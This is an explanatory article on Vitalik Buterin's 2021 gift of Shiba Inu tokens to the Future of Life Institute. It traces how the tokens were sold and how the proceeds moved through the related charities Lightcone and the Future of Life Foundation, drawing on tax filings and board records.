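# Vitalik Buterin's 2021 Shiba Inu donation to the Future of Life Institute

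## How did Shiba Inu tokens come to a charity concerned with existential risk?

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave a large holding of a joke cryptocurrency called Shiba Inu to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He had neither bought the tokens nor asked for them. FLI is a US charity that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, including existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects. It received $481,825 in contributions in 2020 and reported $670.5 million for 2021, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. FLI sold the tokens for less than their value on paper.

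### Half the supply, unasked

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together so that no single company controls it. Its own currency is ether (ETH). Anyone can write a program on Ethereum that creates a new asset, called a token, and records who holds it. A memecoin is a cryptocurrency whose price depends on attention and humour rather than on any claim to earnings or assets. Dogecoin, which began as a joke with a dog for a logo, was the first big memecoin.

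An anonymous developer using the name Ryoshi launched Shiba Inu (SHIB), an imitation of Dogecoin, in August 2020 with a supply of one quadrillion tokens. Ryoshi sent half of them to one of Buterin's wallets, which didn't require his consent because anyone can send tokens to any Ethereum address. Ryoshi put the other half in Uniswap, an exchange that runs as software on Ethereum, so that people could trade SHIB.

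Giving Buterin half of the new currency helped its makers promote it. Balances on Ethereum are public, so promoters could point to his wallet and let buyers infer that he supported the project. *Shiba Inu's shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, a CoinDesk article reposted by MEXC, sums up the pitch as "Vitalik owns half our supply". The makers also used the transfer to claim that the tokens were scarce, describing it as a partial "burn", according to the crypto news site ForkLog. Burning tokens means sending them to an address that nobody can open, which takes them off the market permanently.

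Buterin could open his own wallet, and Ryoshi presented that as a strength. "There is no greatness without vulnerability," Ryoshi wrote in a mock white paper quoted in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021). Ryoshi added that SHIB would grow and survive as long as Buterin did not "rug" its holders, slang for selling his tokens at their expense.

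Other promoters had already tried the trick on a smaller scale. In a June 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Buterin recalled that around the end of 2020 a project called Tellor had put about $50,000 of its tokens in his wallet and then advertised him as a supporter. He sold the tokens publicly as soon as he noticed. He said the Shiba Inu makers were "more clever" because they chose a wallet he could not easily reach, though he allowed that this may have been luck.

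### The wallet in Canada

Shiba Inu (SHIB) rose by nearly 900% in two weeks and peaked at $0.00003791 on 10 May 2021, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021). Dogecoin had reached a total value of about $50 billion after Elon Musk began talking about it, and Buterin thought people bought SHIB because they believed the second-largest dog coin should be worth at least seven or eight billion. Large exchanges such as Binance and Huobi listed it. At the peak price, Buterin's half was worth about $19 billion on paper.

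Buterin had already made a smaller donation from Dogecoin, in which he had invested about $25,000 years earlier. When its price jumped roughly tenfold in a day, he sold half his coins for $4.3 million and gave the money to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty. His SHIB tokens were hard to access because they were in a cold wallet, an account whose private key (the long secret number that authorises payments) is kept off computers connected to the internet. Buterin had split the key into two numbers that added up to it and written each on a separate piece of paper. He had one with him, but the other was in Canada with the laptop he used for the wallet, and pandemic travel rules kept him from going there.

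Buterin phoned his family and had them read out the number they were keeping. He typed it and his own number into a new laptop from Target and added the two. In the account he posted on X in March 2026, his stepmother went into his closet to get the paper.

The same wallet also held 325,000 of Buterin's own ether, worth more than a billion dollars at the time, and he was afraid of losing it. To sell the dog tokens quickly, he had to put the wallet's private key on his everyday computer, where malware might find it. So he first had to move the ether to a new wallet that required several people to approve a payment. A bug in the new wallet or a mistake in the transfer could have lost him all of it, so he spent two days checking the wallet and audited some of its code himself.

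### What he did with the tokens

Buterin began by selling some of the dog tokens for ether. He told Fridman that he had wondered whether the price would collapse after a million dollars of sales, or ten million, or whether he might get as much as 200 million. He sent 13,292 ETH of the proceeds to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs money mainly to global health. In 2026 he said that gift had been worth $50 million. Stockhead's *Buterin recounts ‘insanely crazy’ Shiba Inu story* gives $67 million, apparently in Australian dollars, which is about the same amount. He sent another 1,000 ETH to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds longevity research.

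Most of the SHIB was still in the wallet, and he disposed of it in three lots.

| SHIB | When | Where it went | Value on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 50 trillion | Announced 12 May 2021 | CryptoRelief (Covid relief in India) | $1.2 billion |
| 410.2 trillion | 16 May 2021 | Burned | $6.7 billion |
| About 45.6 trillion | After 16 May 2021 | Apparently FLI | About $730 million at the price of 17 May |

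The first two counts are well documented. Gizmodo Australia reported the amount burned to the last decimal place, and Blockworks' *Token Transparency Shiba Inu* (2026), a disclosure document that draws on blockchain records, gives the same rounded figures for both. The third is calculated from the amount burned. In a note attached to a transaction on the day of the burn, Buterin wrote that he was destroying 90% of his remaining SHIB and would give the other 10% to a charity. If 410.2 trillion was 90%, the other 10% was 45.6 trillion.

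The three lots total about 506 trillion SHIB, close to the 505 trillion that ForkLog reported in the wallet at the start, which suggests that he sold very little SHIB himself. Much of the ether probably came from Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars, two other dog coins whose makers had also sent him about half of each coin's supply.

Buterin burned 90% of the SHIB he had left after the Indian gift, or about 81% of his original holding, which is why some reports say he burned 90% and others say 80%. He told Fridman that he had donated 20% and "dumped" 80%. The dollar figures vary because SHIB's price moved by the hour. Gizmodo Australia, for example, valued the burn at $7.0 billion and the Indian gift at $1.5 billion, using much the same token counts as other reports.

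A more serious discrepancy concerns who got the remainder. As late as October, Fortune (2021) reported that everything Buterin had not burned went to India, which leaves out the third lot. Buterin had told Fridman in June that a second group had received a batch, but he declined to name it because he thought the group would want to announce itself. According to MEXC's copy of the CoinDesk report, he named FLI in his 2026 post and said he had split the remaining SHIB in half between it and CryptoRelief. Lots of 50 and 45.6 trillion roughly fit that description.

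### CryptoRelief and the fall in price

CryptoRelief, formally the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund, was a few weeks old when Buterin donated to it and had delivered about $1.4 million worth of supplies. Sandeep Nailwal, a founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had set it up while India was recording more than 380,000 new cases and 4,000 deaths a day.

McGregor and colleagues reported that SHIB fell by 33% after the gift became public, losing nearly $4 billion in total value. Akita Inu fell by 44% and Dogelon Mars by 57%. The fund had not yet worked out how to sell its tokens, and much of the drop must therefore reflect what traders expected it to do. The gift may not have caused the whole drop, since Buterin had also been selling dog coins and ether fell by 10% the same day. Still, the reaction supported a warning from Kris Marszalek, head of the exchange Crypto.com, that the market was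 too thin to absorb 50 trillion tokens.

The burn four days later destroyed two-fifths of all SHIB but barely moved the price, perhaps because traders had never expected those tokens to reach the market. Some holders complained that Buterin's wallet "was supposed to be a burn address". Buterin said that far more people were pleased that their gambling had ended up paying for something useful.

In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Buterin said he had expected the coins to crash and the fund to get perhaps $25 million for them at most. It got 470 million USDC, a token that tracks the US dollar, which was about 39% of the coins' value on paper and nearly nineteen times his estimate. The fund spent over half of it on the Covid response and on India's longer-term medical infrastructure. Another part went to Balvi, Buterin's programme for open-source work against Covid and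 other airborne diseases.

### FLI before the gift

The other recipient, FLI, was older than CryptoRelief but not much larger. Five people founded it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It made grants, ran educational campaigns, and lobbied governments and the United Nations. It also gave an annual prize to people who had greatly helped the world but received little recognition. The first went to Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who refused to approve the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

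The Future of Life Institute's early money came from a handful of large donors and many small ones. Elon Musk provided the seed funding for what the institute's *Finances* page describes as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, made six grants totalling about $1.9 million. The largest, $1,186,000, was for reducing risks from AI, and the other five were general support of between $100,000 and $250,000 each. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* page also lists $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and reports 1,500 donations in total between the founding and December 2022.

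From 2015 to 2019 FLI took in between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year. In 2020 its revenue fell to $482,479. It spent $468,809 that year and ended it with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $2.36 million. These figures come from its Form 990, the public annual return that most US charities must file. FLI reported no salaries or wages in any year up to 2020, though a charity can also pay people as contractors. The SHIB that Buterin had set aside was worth, on paper, more than fifty times FLI's total revenue over its first seven years, which was about $13.5 million.

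### Why FLI

Buterin had reasons for giving the tokens away that had nothing to do with FLI. He told Fridman that it would be a waste to leave billions of dollars untouched when they could do so much good. In the note of 16 May he added that he did not want to be "a locus of power of that kind", and that people who make coins should give them to charities, not him. The episode also suited his earlier interest in coins that stand for causes, which he had proposed in a 2014 article for *Bitcoin Magazine*. People would buy and accept such a coin because they supported its cause.

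Buterin had not settled on FLI by 16 May and may not have been considering it yet. In the note, he described the future recipient as a "not yet decided" charity with a longer view than CryptoRelief but similar values, which he summarized as preventing large-scale loss of life. The second batch had gone out by the time he spoke to Fridman in early June. If it went to FLI, as his later account implies, he chose the charity within about three weeks.

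Buterin wrote in 2026 that he was persuaded by a roadmap FLI had shown him, which covered all the major categories of risk as well as work for peace. The roadmap closely matches the brief in his note and describes a charity with broad interests, of which AI was one. That breadth matters because Buterin later criticised FLI's turn towards AI policy.

Buterin may not have thought he was giving away a fortune. His guess of $25 million was about the Indian gift, but the second lot was slightly smaller, and SHIB had fallen by about a third in the days between. In June he told Fridman he was impressed by how much the charities had managed to get for their coins, so if he had underestimated the gift, he knew it by then.

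FLI calls the gift "unconditional" and says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The statement appears on a web page that also includes FLI's financial accounts for 2025, four years after the gift. Buterin does not contradict it in his own account. He describes a plan that he found convincing, but does not say that he made the gift conditional on FLI following it.

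## How much was the gift worth once it was sold?

FLI probably received about 45.6 trillion SHIB, worth about $730 million at the price of 17 May 2021. It could not have sold them all at that price. A quoted price comes from the latest trade, which may have involved only a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens, and there is no guarantee that anyone will pay as much for the next trillion.

CryptoRelief faced the same difficulty. Kris Marszalek of Crypto.com told Fortune (2021) that the "real dollar amount is likely much lower" than the quoted value, and he advised the fund to sell slowly.

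### Price impact

When there are few buyers, a large sale pushes the price down as it goes along, an effect traders call price impact. It is easiest to calculate on an exchange like Uniswap, where Ryoshi had put half of all SHIB. Traders there swap tokens with a pool of two assets, and a formula sets the price. In the simplest version, the product of the two quantities must stay constant.

Suppose a pool holds one trillion tokens and $10 million, which makes the price $10 per million tokens. A seller then adds another trillion tokens, worth $10 million at that price. The pool now has twice as many tokens, so it must end up with half as many dollars, and the seller gets $5 million before fees. The pool is left with $5 million and two trillion tokens, and the price falls to $2.50 per million, a quarter of what it was.

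More generally, if the pool starts with D dollars and the seller brings tokens quoted at V dollars, the seller receives D × V / (D + V). With $10 million on each side, that gives:

| Quoted value of the tokens sold | Seller receives | Share of quoted value | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.91 million | 91% | 17% |
| $10 million | $5 million | 50% | 75% |
| $100 million | $9.1 million | 9% | 99% |

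However many tokens the seller brings, the proceeds never reach $10 million, because that is all the money in the pool.

Selling in small lots raises more money only if new buyers turn up between sales. If nobody else trades between sales, ten lots of 100 billion tokens bring in the same $5 million as one sale of a trillion, since each lot starts at the price where the last one ended. If new buyers return the pool to its starting point after each sale, the ten lots bring in $9.1 million.

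Real sellers can also split up a sale. They can use other pools, use exchanges such as Binance that match them with buyers' standing offers, or sell a large block privately to a trading firm, usually at a discount. But waiting is risky, because the price may fall for unrelated reasons. Ethereum's records are also public, so other holders can see a big wallet start to move its tokens and try to sell first.

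### Three figures for one gift

Buterin expected that selling the tokens would push down their price and wipe out nearly all of the gift's value. According to MEXC, he thought the recipients would convert only $10 million to $25 million. In March 2026 he said they had cashed out about $500 million. FLI recorded the tokens' value as $665.8 million.

Some reports attribute the $500 million to FLI alone, but the MEXC article says both FLI and CryptoRelief managed "to liquidate roughly $500 million in tokens", which could mean that amount combined or each.

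The $500 million must be FLI's share, not a combined total for both charities. Buterin had reported 470 million USDC for CryptoRelief alone, so a combined total of $500 million would leave about $30 million for FLI, whose assets grew from $2.4 million to $537.2 million during 2021. CryptoRelief also got roughly $500 million, which means the two charities together received about $1 billion for their dog coins. Buterin had thought the market might yield a few tens of millions.

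The $665.8 million figure comes from FLI's 2021 tax return. Intellispect, a website that compiles charities' filings, lists the exact amount of noncash contributions as $665,882,523, which most reports cut to $665.8 million rather than round to $665.9 million. FLI calls the gift "widely-reported" on its Finances page but gives no dollar value there, which may be one reason the tax return's figure has become standard.

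### What the tax return shows

When a charity receives property, it reports the property's value at that time as a contribution. If it later sells the property for less, it leaves the contribution unchanged and reports the shortfall on another line as a loss on asset sales. The contributions on FLI's Form 990 for 2021 therefore include a large sum that FLI never turned into cash.

The figures below come from ProPublica's and Intellispect's summaries of the return. The amounts for cash contributions and other changes were calculated by subtraction from the other figures.

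| FLI in 2021 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Noncash contributions | 665.88 |
| Cash contributions | 4.65 |
| Investment income | 2.56 |
| Loss on asset sales | −123.56 |
| **Total revenue** | **549.53** |
| Expenses | −16.07 |
| Net assets at the start of the year | 2.36 |
| Other changes | 1.24 |
| **Net assets at the end of the year** | **537.06** |

The other changes are probably gains on investments that FLI still held, which Form 990 leaves out of revenue.

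Subtracting the loss from the noncash contributions leaves $542.3 million, or 81% of the recorded value. This is the best available estimate of what the tokens sold for, and it is more than twenty times the top of Buterin's range. It is somewhat above his figure of $500 million, but that was a round number he gave from memory nearly five years later.

The estimate could be too high or too low, because the loss line covers everything FLI sold that year. FLI may have exchanged some SHIB for ether or another cryptocurrency and later sold that for dollars, in which case the line would also include any gain or loss on the second sale. For the SHIB to have brought in exactly $500 million, FLI would have had to lose about $166 million on it and gain about $42 million on other assets. That is possible, but the return contains no evidence of it. The noncash contributions may also include other dog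 coins or gifts from other donors. The other donors' gifts were very likely a small part of the total, since FLI had raised so little in earlier years.

FLI may also have kept some of its tokens past the end of the year. A charity reports a loss on a sale only once it has sold something, so any unsold SHIB would be part of the $542.3 million without having produced any money. The balance sheet for 31 December 2021 doesn't show whether FLI had any left. It lists $78.0 million in cash and savings, $250,000 in loans FLI had made, $335.0 million in "other securities" (those not traded on a public market), and $123.9 million in "other assets". The return's summary does not break down the last two categories, and some of what they contain could have been cryptocurrency.

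Strictly, the $542.3 million is FLI's proceeds plus the book value of anything it had not yet sold. The distinction matters little for judging how much the gift added to FLI's means, because FLI spent only $16.1 million during the year and ended it with $537.1 million in net assets and $100,907 in debts.

Net assets are also the right measure of FLI's wealth at the time. The $665.8 million is sometimes given as the size of its endowment in 2021, but its net assets at the end of that year were $128.8 million lower. FLI then reported a further $90.0 million loss on asset sales in 2022.

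### The valuation and the sale

The apparent size of the loss depends on the day FLI valued the tokens. Under US accounting rules, charities must record donated property at its fair value when they receive it. Intellispect's summary does not include Schedule M, the part of the return where a charity states how it valued gifts of property, but the amount suggests an approximate date. If the whole $665.9 million was for 45.6 trillion SHIB, FLI valued them at $14.60 per million, 9% below the price of about $16 on 17 May. That difference was small for a coin that had just lost a third of its value on the news of the Indian gift, so the amount is consistent with a transfer within a few days of the burn.

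The $123.6 million loss therefore does not measure the price impact of FLI's sales. Part of it may come from a fall in SHIB's price that would have happened anyway, and part may be commission, because the gain or loss reported on Form 990 is net of selling costs.

Comparing the two charities by the share of paper value they received overstates how much better FLI did. FLI got about 81% of its tokens' paper value and CryptoRelief about 39%, but the $1.2 billion usually given for CryptoRelief's tokens dates from the announcement, before traders had reacted, while FLI's valuation came after the price had dropped. A comparison by token avoids this problem. CryptoRelief got about $9.4 million per trillion SHIB and FLI about $11.9 million, roughly a quarter more. The two gifts together made up about 16% of the SHIB remaining after Buterin's burn, and each charity's sales would have tended to lower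 the price for the other.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) seems to have begun selling almost at once, since the charities' proceeds had already impressed Buterin by early June 2021. In July, FLI announced a grants programme of $25 million over several years, which it credited to the generosity of Buterin "and the Shiba Inu community". The community did contribute, though mostly unintentionally, because the dollars came from people who bought SHIB. The programme would use less than 5% of the estimated proceeds, so its size is little indication of how much of the gift FLI had sold by then.

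The return contains only hints about who handled the sale. FLI had four employees at the end of 2021. It listed its president, Max Tegmark, and its secretary, Anthony Aguirre, at 15 hours a week each, and its treasurer, Meia Chita-Tegmark, at 10 hours, unpaid. It seems unlikely that they sold half a billion dollars' worth of a volatile token without outside help. FLI paid $78,046 for investment management that year, less than 0.02% of the estimated proceeds. It also paid $1.47 million for services grouped as "other" in the summary. A broker's fee could be included in that amount or in the loss on asset sales. A trading firm that bought the tokens outright might have charged no fee and made its money by paying FLI less than the market price.

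## Where did the money go, and who controls it?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started 2022 with $537.1 million and ended it with $11.6 million. It lost $150.8 million on investments and gave away $372.7 million. About half of what it gave away went to two new charities run by four of FLI's five directors. One of these charities, the Lightcone Foundation, now provides nearly all of FLI's income.

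### The sum for 2022

The figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*.

| FLI in 2022 | $ |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 537,063,467 |
| Donations, dividends and interest | 4,379,412 |
| Investment losses | −150,826,323 |
| Grants | −372,709,520 |
| Other costs | −6,329,533 |
| **Net assets at the end of the year** | **11,577,503** |

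Donors gave only $21,898 of the income. The rest was dividends and interest.

The investment losses equaled 28% of what FLI had owned in January. According to ProPublica, $90.0 million came from asset sales. The remaining $60.8 million was therefore a fall in the value of assets FLI had not sold. FLI had only $11.4 million in investments at the end of December, so most of that fall was probably on securities it gave away during the year.

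Neither the accounts nor ProPublica's summary identifies the assets that lost value. US shares fell by about a fifth in 2022 and ether by about two-thirds. FLI started the year with about $459 million in assets other than cash and loans, and its losses came to about a third of that, more than a broad portfolio of shares would have lost. If FLI still held some of the money in cryptocurrency, it had sold it or given it away by the end of the year, when its digital assets were worth $28,400.

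### Tracing the grants

FLI gave $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25,025,000 to establish the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), according to Kindora, a website that compiles grants from tax filings. The Lightcone Foundation makes grants and is unrelated to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the web forum LessWrong. FLF starts new organisations that share FLI's aims.

Kindora wrongly dates both grants to 2025. In their 2022 tax returns, which the website Siviq reproduces, Lightcone and FLF each reported receiving exactly the amount of its grant that year. FLF spent nothing in 2022 and kept its money in savings.

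That leaves $185.1 million in grants. Neither ProPublica's summary nor Kindora's list identifies who received most of it. Some of the smaller grants on Kindora's list, such as $2.95 million to the Improve the News Foundation, may date from 2022. But even counting every listed grant that could date from that year, about $165 million has no identified recipient. FLI's own *2022 Grants* page doesn't resolve this, since it covers only "some of" that year's awards to institutions.

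The money may have gone abroad. Kindora's list includes only American recipients, and charities report foreign grants separately, on Schedule F of Form 990. Lightcone's return lists a related grantmaking body in Geneva called Future of Life Institute Europe. A large grant to it would not have appeared on Kindora's list, but there is no evidence that it received any of the missing money. FLI's full 2022 return should show whether the money left the country, but it may not name the recipient, because Siviq's copy of FLI's 2024 return lists foreign grants only by region.

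### What Lightcone owns

Lightcone received $112.6 million of its founding grant as publicly traded securities and apparently received the rest in cash. By the end of 2022 it had invested nearly everything.

| Lightcone at the end of 2022 | $ |
|---|---|
| Publicly traded securities | 129,516,323 |
| Shares in private companies | 11,626,506 |
| Hedge funds | 6,484,799 |
| Other assets | 65,512 |
| Cash | 100 |
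| **Total** | **147,693,240** |

Lightcone had no debts and no employees. It had made one grant, of $10 million, and its investments had lost $5.6 million in value.

Its latest reported assets appear to be $174.4 million, according to Kindora. Kindora dates the figure to 2026, but it is almost certainly from the end of 2024, because the same entry gives expenses of $34.1 million, and Lightcone's listed grants reach that total only if they include a $21.05 million grant that FLI received in 2024.

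Lightcone therefore grew while giving money away. Kindora lists $46.0 million in grants that Lightcone made after 2022 and $6.5 million that it received from FLI, probably in 2023. To end up with $174.4 million, Lightcone must also have gained about $66 million from investments or other gifts. US shares rose by about half over those two years, so investments alone could explain the gain.

### Supporting organisations and donor-advised funds

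FLI founded FLF, but FLI is legally a supporting organisation of FLF, as is Lightcone. A supporting organisation is a charity whose legal purpose is to support one or more named public charities.

The reason probably lies in US tax law, which treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies for another status. Private foundations pay tax on their investment income and must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year. A charity can normally avoid this by getting at least a third of its support from the public, but gifts from one donor count toward that third only up to 2% of total support. FLF had one big donor, and its return shows that only $500,718 of the $25.0 million it received counted as public support. It still avoided private foundation status because the test does not apply to a charity's first five years.

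FLI would have had a similar problem after Buterin's gift. A supporting organisation doesn't have to pass the public support test, since it takes its status from the charity it supports. FLF's exemption from the test should run out after 2026, and it will then need enough public support of its own.

FLI and Lightcone are both "Type II" supporting organisations, which means that the same people control them and the charity they support, FLF. Neither has to give FLF any money. Lightcone counted its $10 million grant in 2022 as support for FLF, even though the money went elsewhere, because the two have the same mission. FLI counted all $17.4 million of its 2024 spending in the same way.

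The $10 million went to a donor-advised fund at Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a California charity that manages many such funds. The community foundation legally owns the money and makes grants from it on Lightcone's recommendation. Lightcone wrote in its return that it "closely advises and monitors" how the money is distributed. Outsiders usually cannot tell which fund paid for which grant, because charities that run donor-advised funds report grants from all their funds together.

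Lightcone has since given the community foundation another $10.75 million, and FLI separately gave it $10 million for "charitable work in support of FLI's mission". The foundation may have passed some of this money directly to specific projects, as it did in 2024 with a $2.5 million grant from FLI.

### The money comes back

Lightcone began paying FLI in 2023. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Kindora and FLI's *Audited Financial Statements*, and those for 2025 come from FLI's *Financial Statements*. The amounts from other donors are the contributions FLI received minus Lightcone's.

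| Year | From Lightcone | From all other donors | FLI's net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4,250,000 | $624,714 | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21,050,000 | $86,620 | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45,197,838 | $36,821 | $4.3 million |

FLI received the 2023 and 2024 payments as investments, which it sold as it needed cash. If the $6.5 million that FLI sent to Lightcone dates from 2023, then FLI sent Lightcone more that year than it got back, and around 70% of the $9.2 million FLI reported in grants for 2023 went to its own sister charity.

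The auditors noted that a single donor provided 99% of FLI's revenue in 2025. FLI spent $46.2 million that year and ended it with total assets of $5.7 million. Without another payment from Lightcone, it could have kept spending at that rate for only about six weeks.

But those assets are a poor guide to FLI's means, because FLI doesn't need large reserves while Lightcone, a sister charity with many times as much money, pays its bills. The two publish separate accounts, so FLI's balance sheet alone makes it look like a small charity, even though it spends eight times what it owns. Adding all of Lightcone's assets to FLI's would overstate FLI's means, since Lightcone also funds other groups. Of the $46.0 million in later grants that Kindora lists, $25.3 million went to FLI, $9.9 million to three related charities (the Improve the News Foundation, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Civil Liberties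 Foundation), and the rest to Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

### Is it an endowment?

Funds functioning as an endowment are money that a charity's own board has decided to invest for the long term. The board can change its mind and spend all of it. In a donor-restricted endowment, the kind people usually picture, the donor requires the charity to keep the money, and the charity can spend only the income or a modest share of the fund each year.

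Buterin's gift was unconditional, so it did not create a donor-restricted endowment. In an earlier version of its Finances page, the Future of Life Institute said it had covered the gap between income and spending in 2024 "out of our endowment". It now says more precisely that the money for 2025 came from "our funds functioning as an endowment".

"Our" is still a loose description, because FLI's auditors recorded the money as a grant from Lightcone, a separate legal body. On Form 990, charities must state whether they held either kind of endowment, directly or through a related organisation. FLI answered no for 2024. Lightcone also answered no for 2022, although it classed all $147.7 million of its net assets as subject to donor restrictions. Lightcone's contributions all came from a related organisation, evidently FLI, so FLI, not Buterin, would have set any restrictions. They may only require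 Lightcone to spend the money on the mission it shares with FLF.

Whether Lightcone works as an endowment depends mainly on how fast it spends. Endowments commonly pay out around 4% or 5% a year to last indefinitely. Lightcone's payment to FLI in 2025 was 26% of the assets it seems to have had at the start of that year. If it pays out the same amount every year, it will run out of money in about four years unless its investments do very well or somebody gives it more. FLI says the gift provides "long-term stability", and it could have done so if spending had stayed at the 2023 or 2024 level. At the 2025 level, it looks more like a fund that FLI is spending down, unless the untraced $185 million is also available.

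### Who is on the boards

Lightcone had four directors in 2022: Max Tegmark as president, Anthony Aguirre as secretary, Meia Chita-Tegmark as treasurer, and Jaan Tallinn. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married. All four directors also sat on FLI's five-member board, along with Viktoriya Krakovna. The same four ran FLF, according to its tax return on Siviq.

Lightcone reported that only one of its four directors was independent. This was presumably Tallinn, because FLI paid the other three that year: $466,421 to Tegmark, $391,144 to Aguirre and $91,827 to Chita-Tegmark. FLF reported the same four people as independent. Form 990 generally doesn't count directors as independent if they receive substantial pay from the charity or a related one, so Lightcone's count looks more accurate. FLI reported two independent directors out of five in 2024.

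The overlap continued in 2025, when FLI's executive director was also on the boards of Lightcone, FLF and five other charities. FLI and FLF also pay some of each other's costs. At the end of that year, FLF owed FLI $959,308, mainly for staff and other shared expenses, and FLI owed FLF $430,343 for consultants.

### Independence and control

FLI argues that the gift protects its independence. It takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). Most advocacy groups would find it costly to turn down so many donors, but FLI can afford to. It can also take positions that offend almost any potential donor. Donors other than Lightcone gave it $36,821 in 2025, and losing all of them would have made no practical difference.

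Nobody outside FLI has much power to make it change course. A charity that depends on outside donors has to convince them every year or two that its work is worth funding, whereas FLI's directors have to convince the directors of Lightcone, who in 2022 were four of the same five people. This is legal, and common control is part of the definition of a Type II supporting organisation. The money must go to charitable purposes, but within that broad limit a handful of people decide how much FLI can spend, what it spends it on and which related charities get the rest.

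FLI's conflict-of-interest policy does not solve this problem. Such policies work best when only one director has a conflict and the others can decide without them. If everyone who sits on both boards had to stay out of decisions about payments from Lightcone to FLI, Krakovna would decide alone for FLI and nobody would be left to decide for Lightcone. The policy is more useful for pay. FLI said a subcommittee of independent directors had set its pay by looking at what similar jobs paid elsewhere. Lightcone reported that it had identified no conflicts of interest for 2022, and FLI reported the same for 2024. ProPublica marks FLI's 2022 return as reporting "conflict of interest transactions" but gives no details, and the label can cover ordinary dealings with directors or their relatives.

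FLI has also reworded the statement about donors on its Finances page. It previously said that donors did not influence its positions, with the one exception of Tallinn, a past donor. It now says that he takes part as one of five directors, under the same policy as the others, and that no other past or present donor has any influence. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts if Lightcone counts as a donor, because Lightcone's directors also sit on the board that oversees FLI's positions. FLI presumably means donors outside the organisation.

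None of these returns lists Buterin as a director of FLI, Lightcone or FLF, which is consistent with FLI's statement that he has no role in its decisions. Because his gift was unconditional, he had no legal claim on how FLI used it. Once FLI could draw on Lightcone, he also couldn't pressure FLI by refusing to give more.

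## How did the money change FLI, and why did Buterin distance himself?

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent about 22 times as much as in an average year from 2015 to 2019. It spent the money on research grants and staff, and increasingly on adverts and political campaigns. In March 2026 Buterin said publicly that he had doubts about the campaigns and did not want people to treat FLI's policies as his own.

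### Spending before and after the gift

The totals for 2020 and 2021 come from ProPublica, and the later figures from the accounts of the Future of Life Institute.

| Year | Total ($ million) | Grants | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.47 | – | – |
| 2021 | 16.1 | – | – |
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 7.1 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 10.1 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 19.5 |

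FLI spent almost a hundred times as much in 2025 as in 2020, but its 2020 spending was unusually low. It spent between $1.3 million and $3.0 million in each year from 2015 to 2019.

Half of the 2022 total in the grants column went to the two related charities FLI was setting up, and FLI probably sent one of them, the Lightcone Foundation, another $6.5 million in 2023. Excluding that transfer, FLI spent $9.8 million in 2023, including $2.7 million in grants.

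The last column shows FLI's own growth better because it excludes grants. That figure tripled between 2022 and 2025. There is no matching figure for 2021, but FLI paid only $191,276 in salaries that year, so most of the $16.1 million was presumably grants. By 2024 it had 29 employees, according to its tax return on Siviq. In February 2026 it reported more than 35 full-time staff in the US and Europe.

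### What it spent the money on

Grants took 58% of FLI's spending in 2025. The largest other items, in millions of dollars, were:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Payroll | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Contracts and awards | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Travel and events | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Spending on marketing grew sixfold in two years, faster than any other category, but was still only an eighth of the total. Grants made up two-thirds of the increase in spending between 2024 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 accounts do not list the recipients, so they don't show whether the extra money went mainly to research or to other groups' advocacy.

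The 2024 return does list grantees. These were the five largest in the US:

| Grantee | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | Several sponsored projects | $2,470,096 |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence | General support | $1,500,000 |
| Federation of American Scientists | AI's effect on global risk | $750,000 |
| CAF America | University research on nuclear war | $619,861 |
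| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $365,000 |

The community foundation passed its grant on to groups including Encode, which campaigns for AI legislation; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; and the Elders, a group of former world leaders. The grant also funded more research on nuclear war.

FLI had not dropped nuclear risk by 2024. None of its US grants that year had biosafety as their stated purpose, although the Federation of American Scientists (2026) covered biosecurity in its project with FLI, an 18-month study of how AI affects other dangers. FLI still pursued parts of the broad roadmap that had persuaded Buterin in 2021, but often as questions about AI.

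FLI's biggest contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, a French company that received $1.45 million for research on computer security. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, got $1.12 million, and the law firm Dentons got $439,130 for strategic advice and lobbying.

### From fellowships to television

FLI's first big public use of the gift was to fund academic research. Soon after announcing the $25 million grants programme in 2021, it set up the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety, which support doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. Daniel Filan announced them on the EA Forum. The fellowships put Buterin's name on FLI's work, even though he had no say in it.

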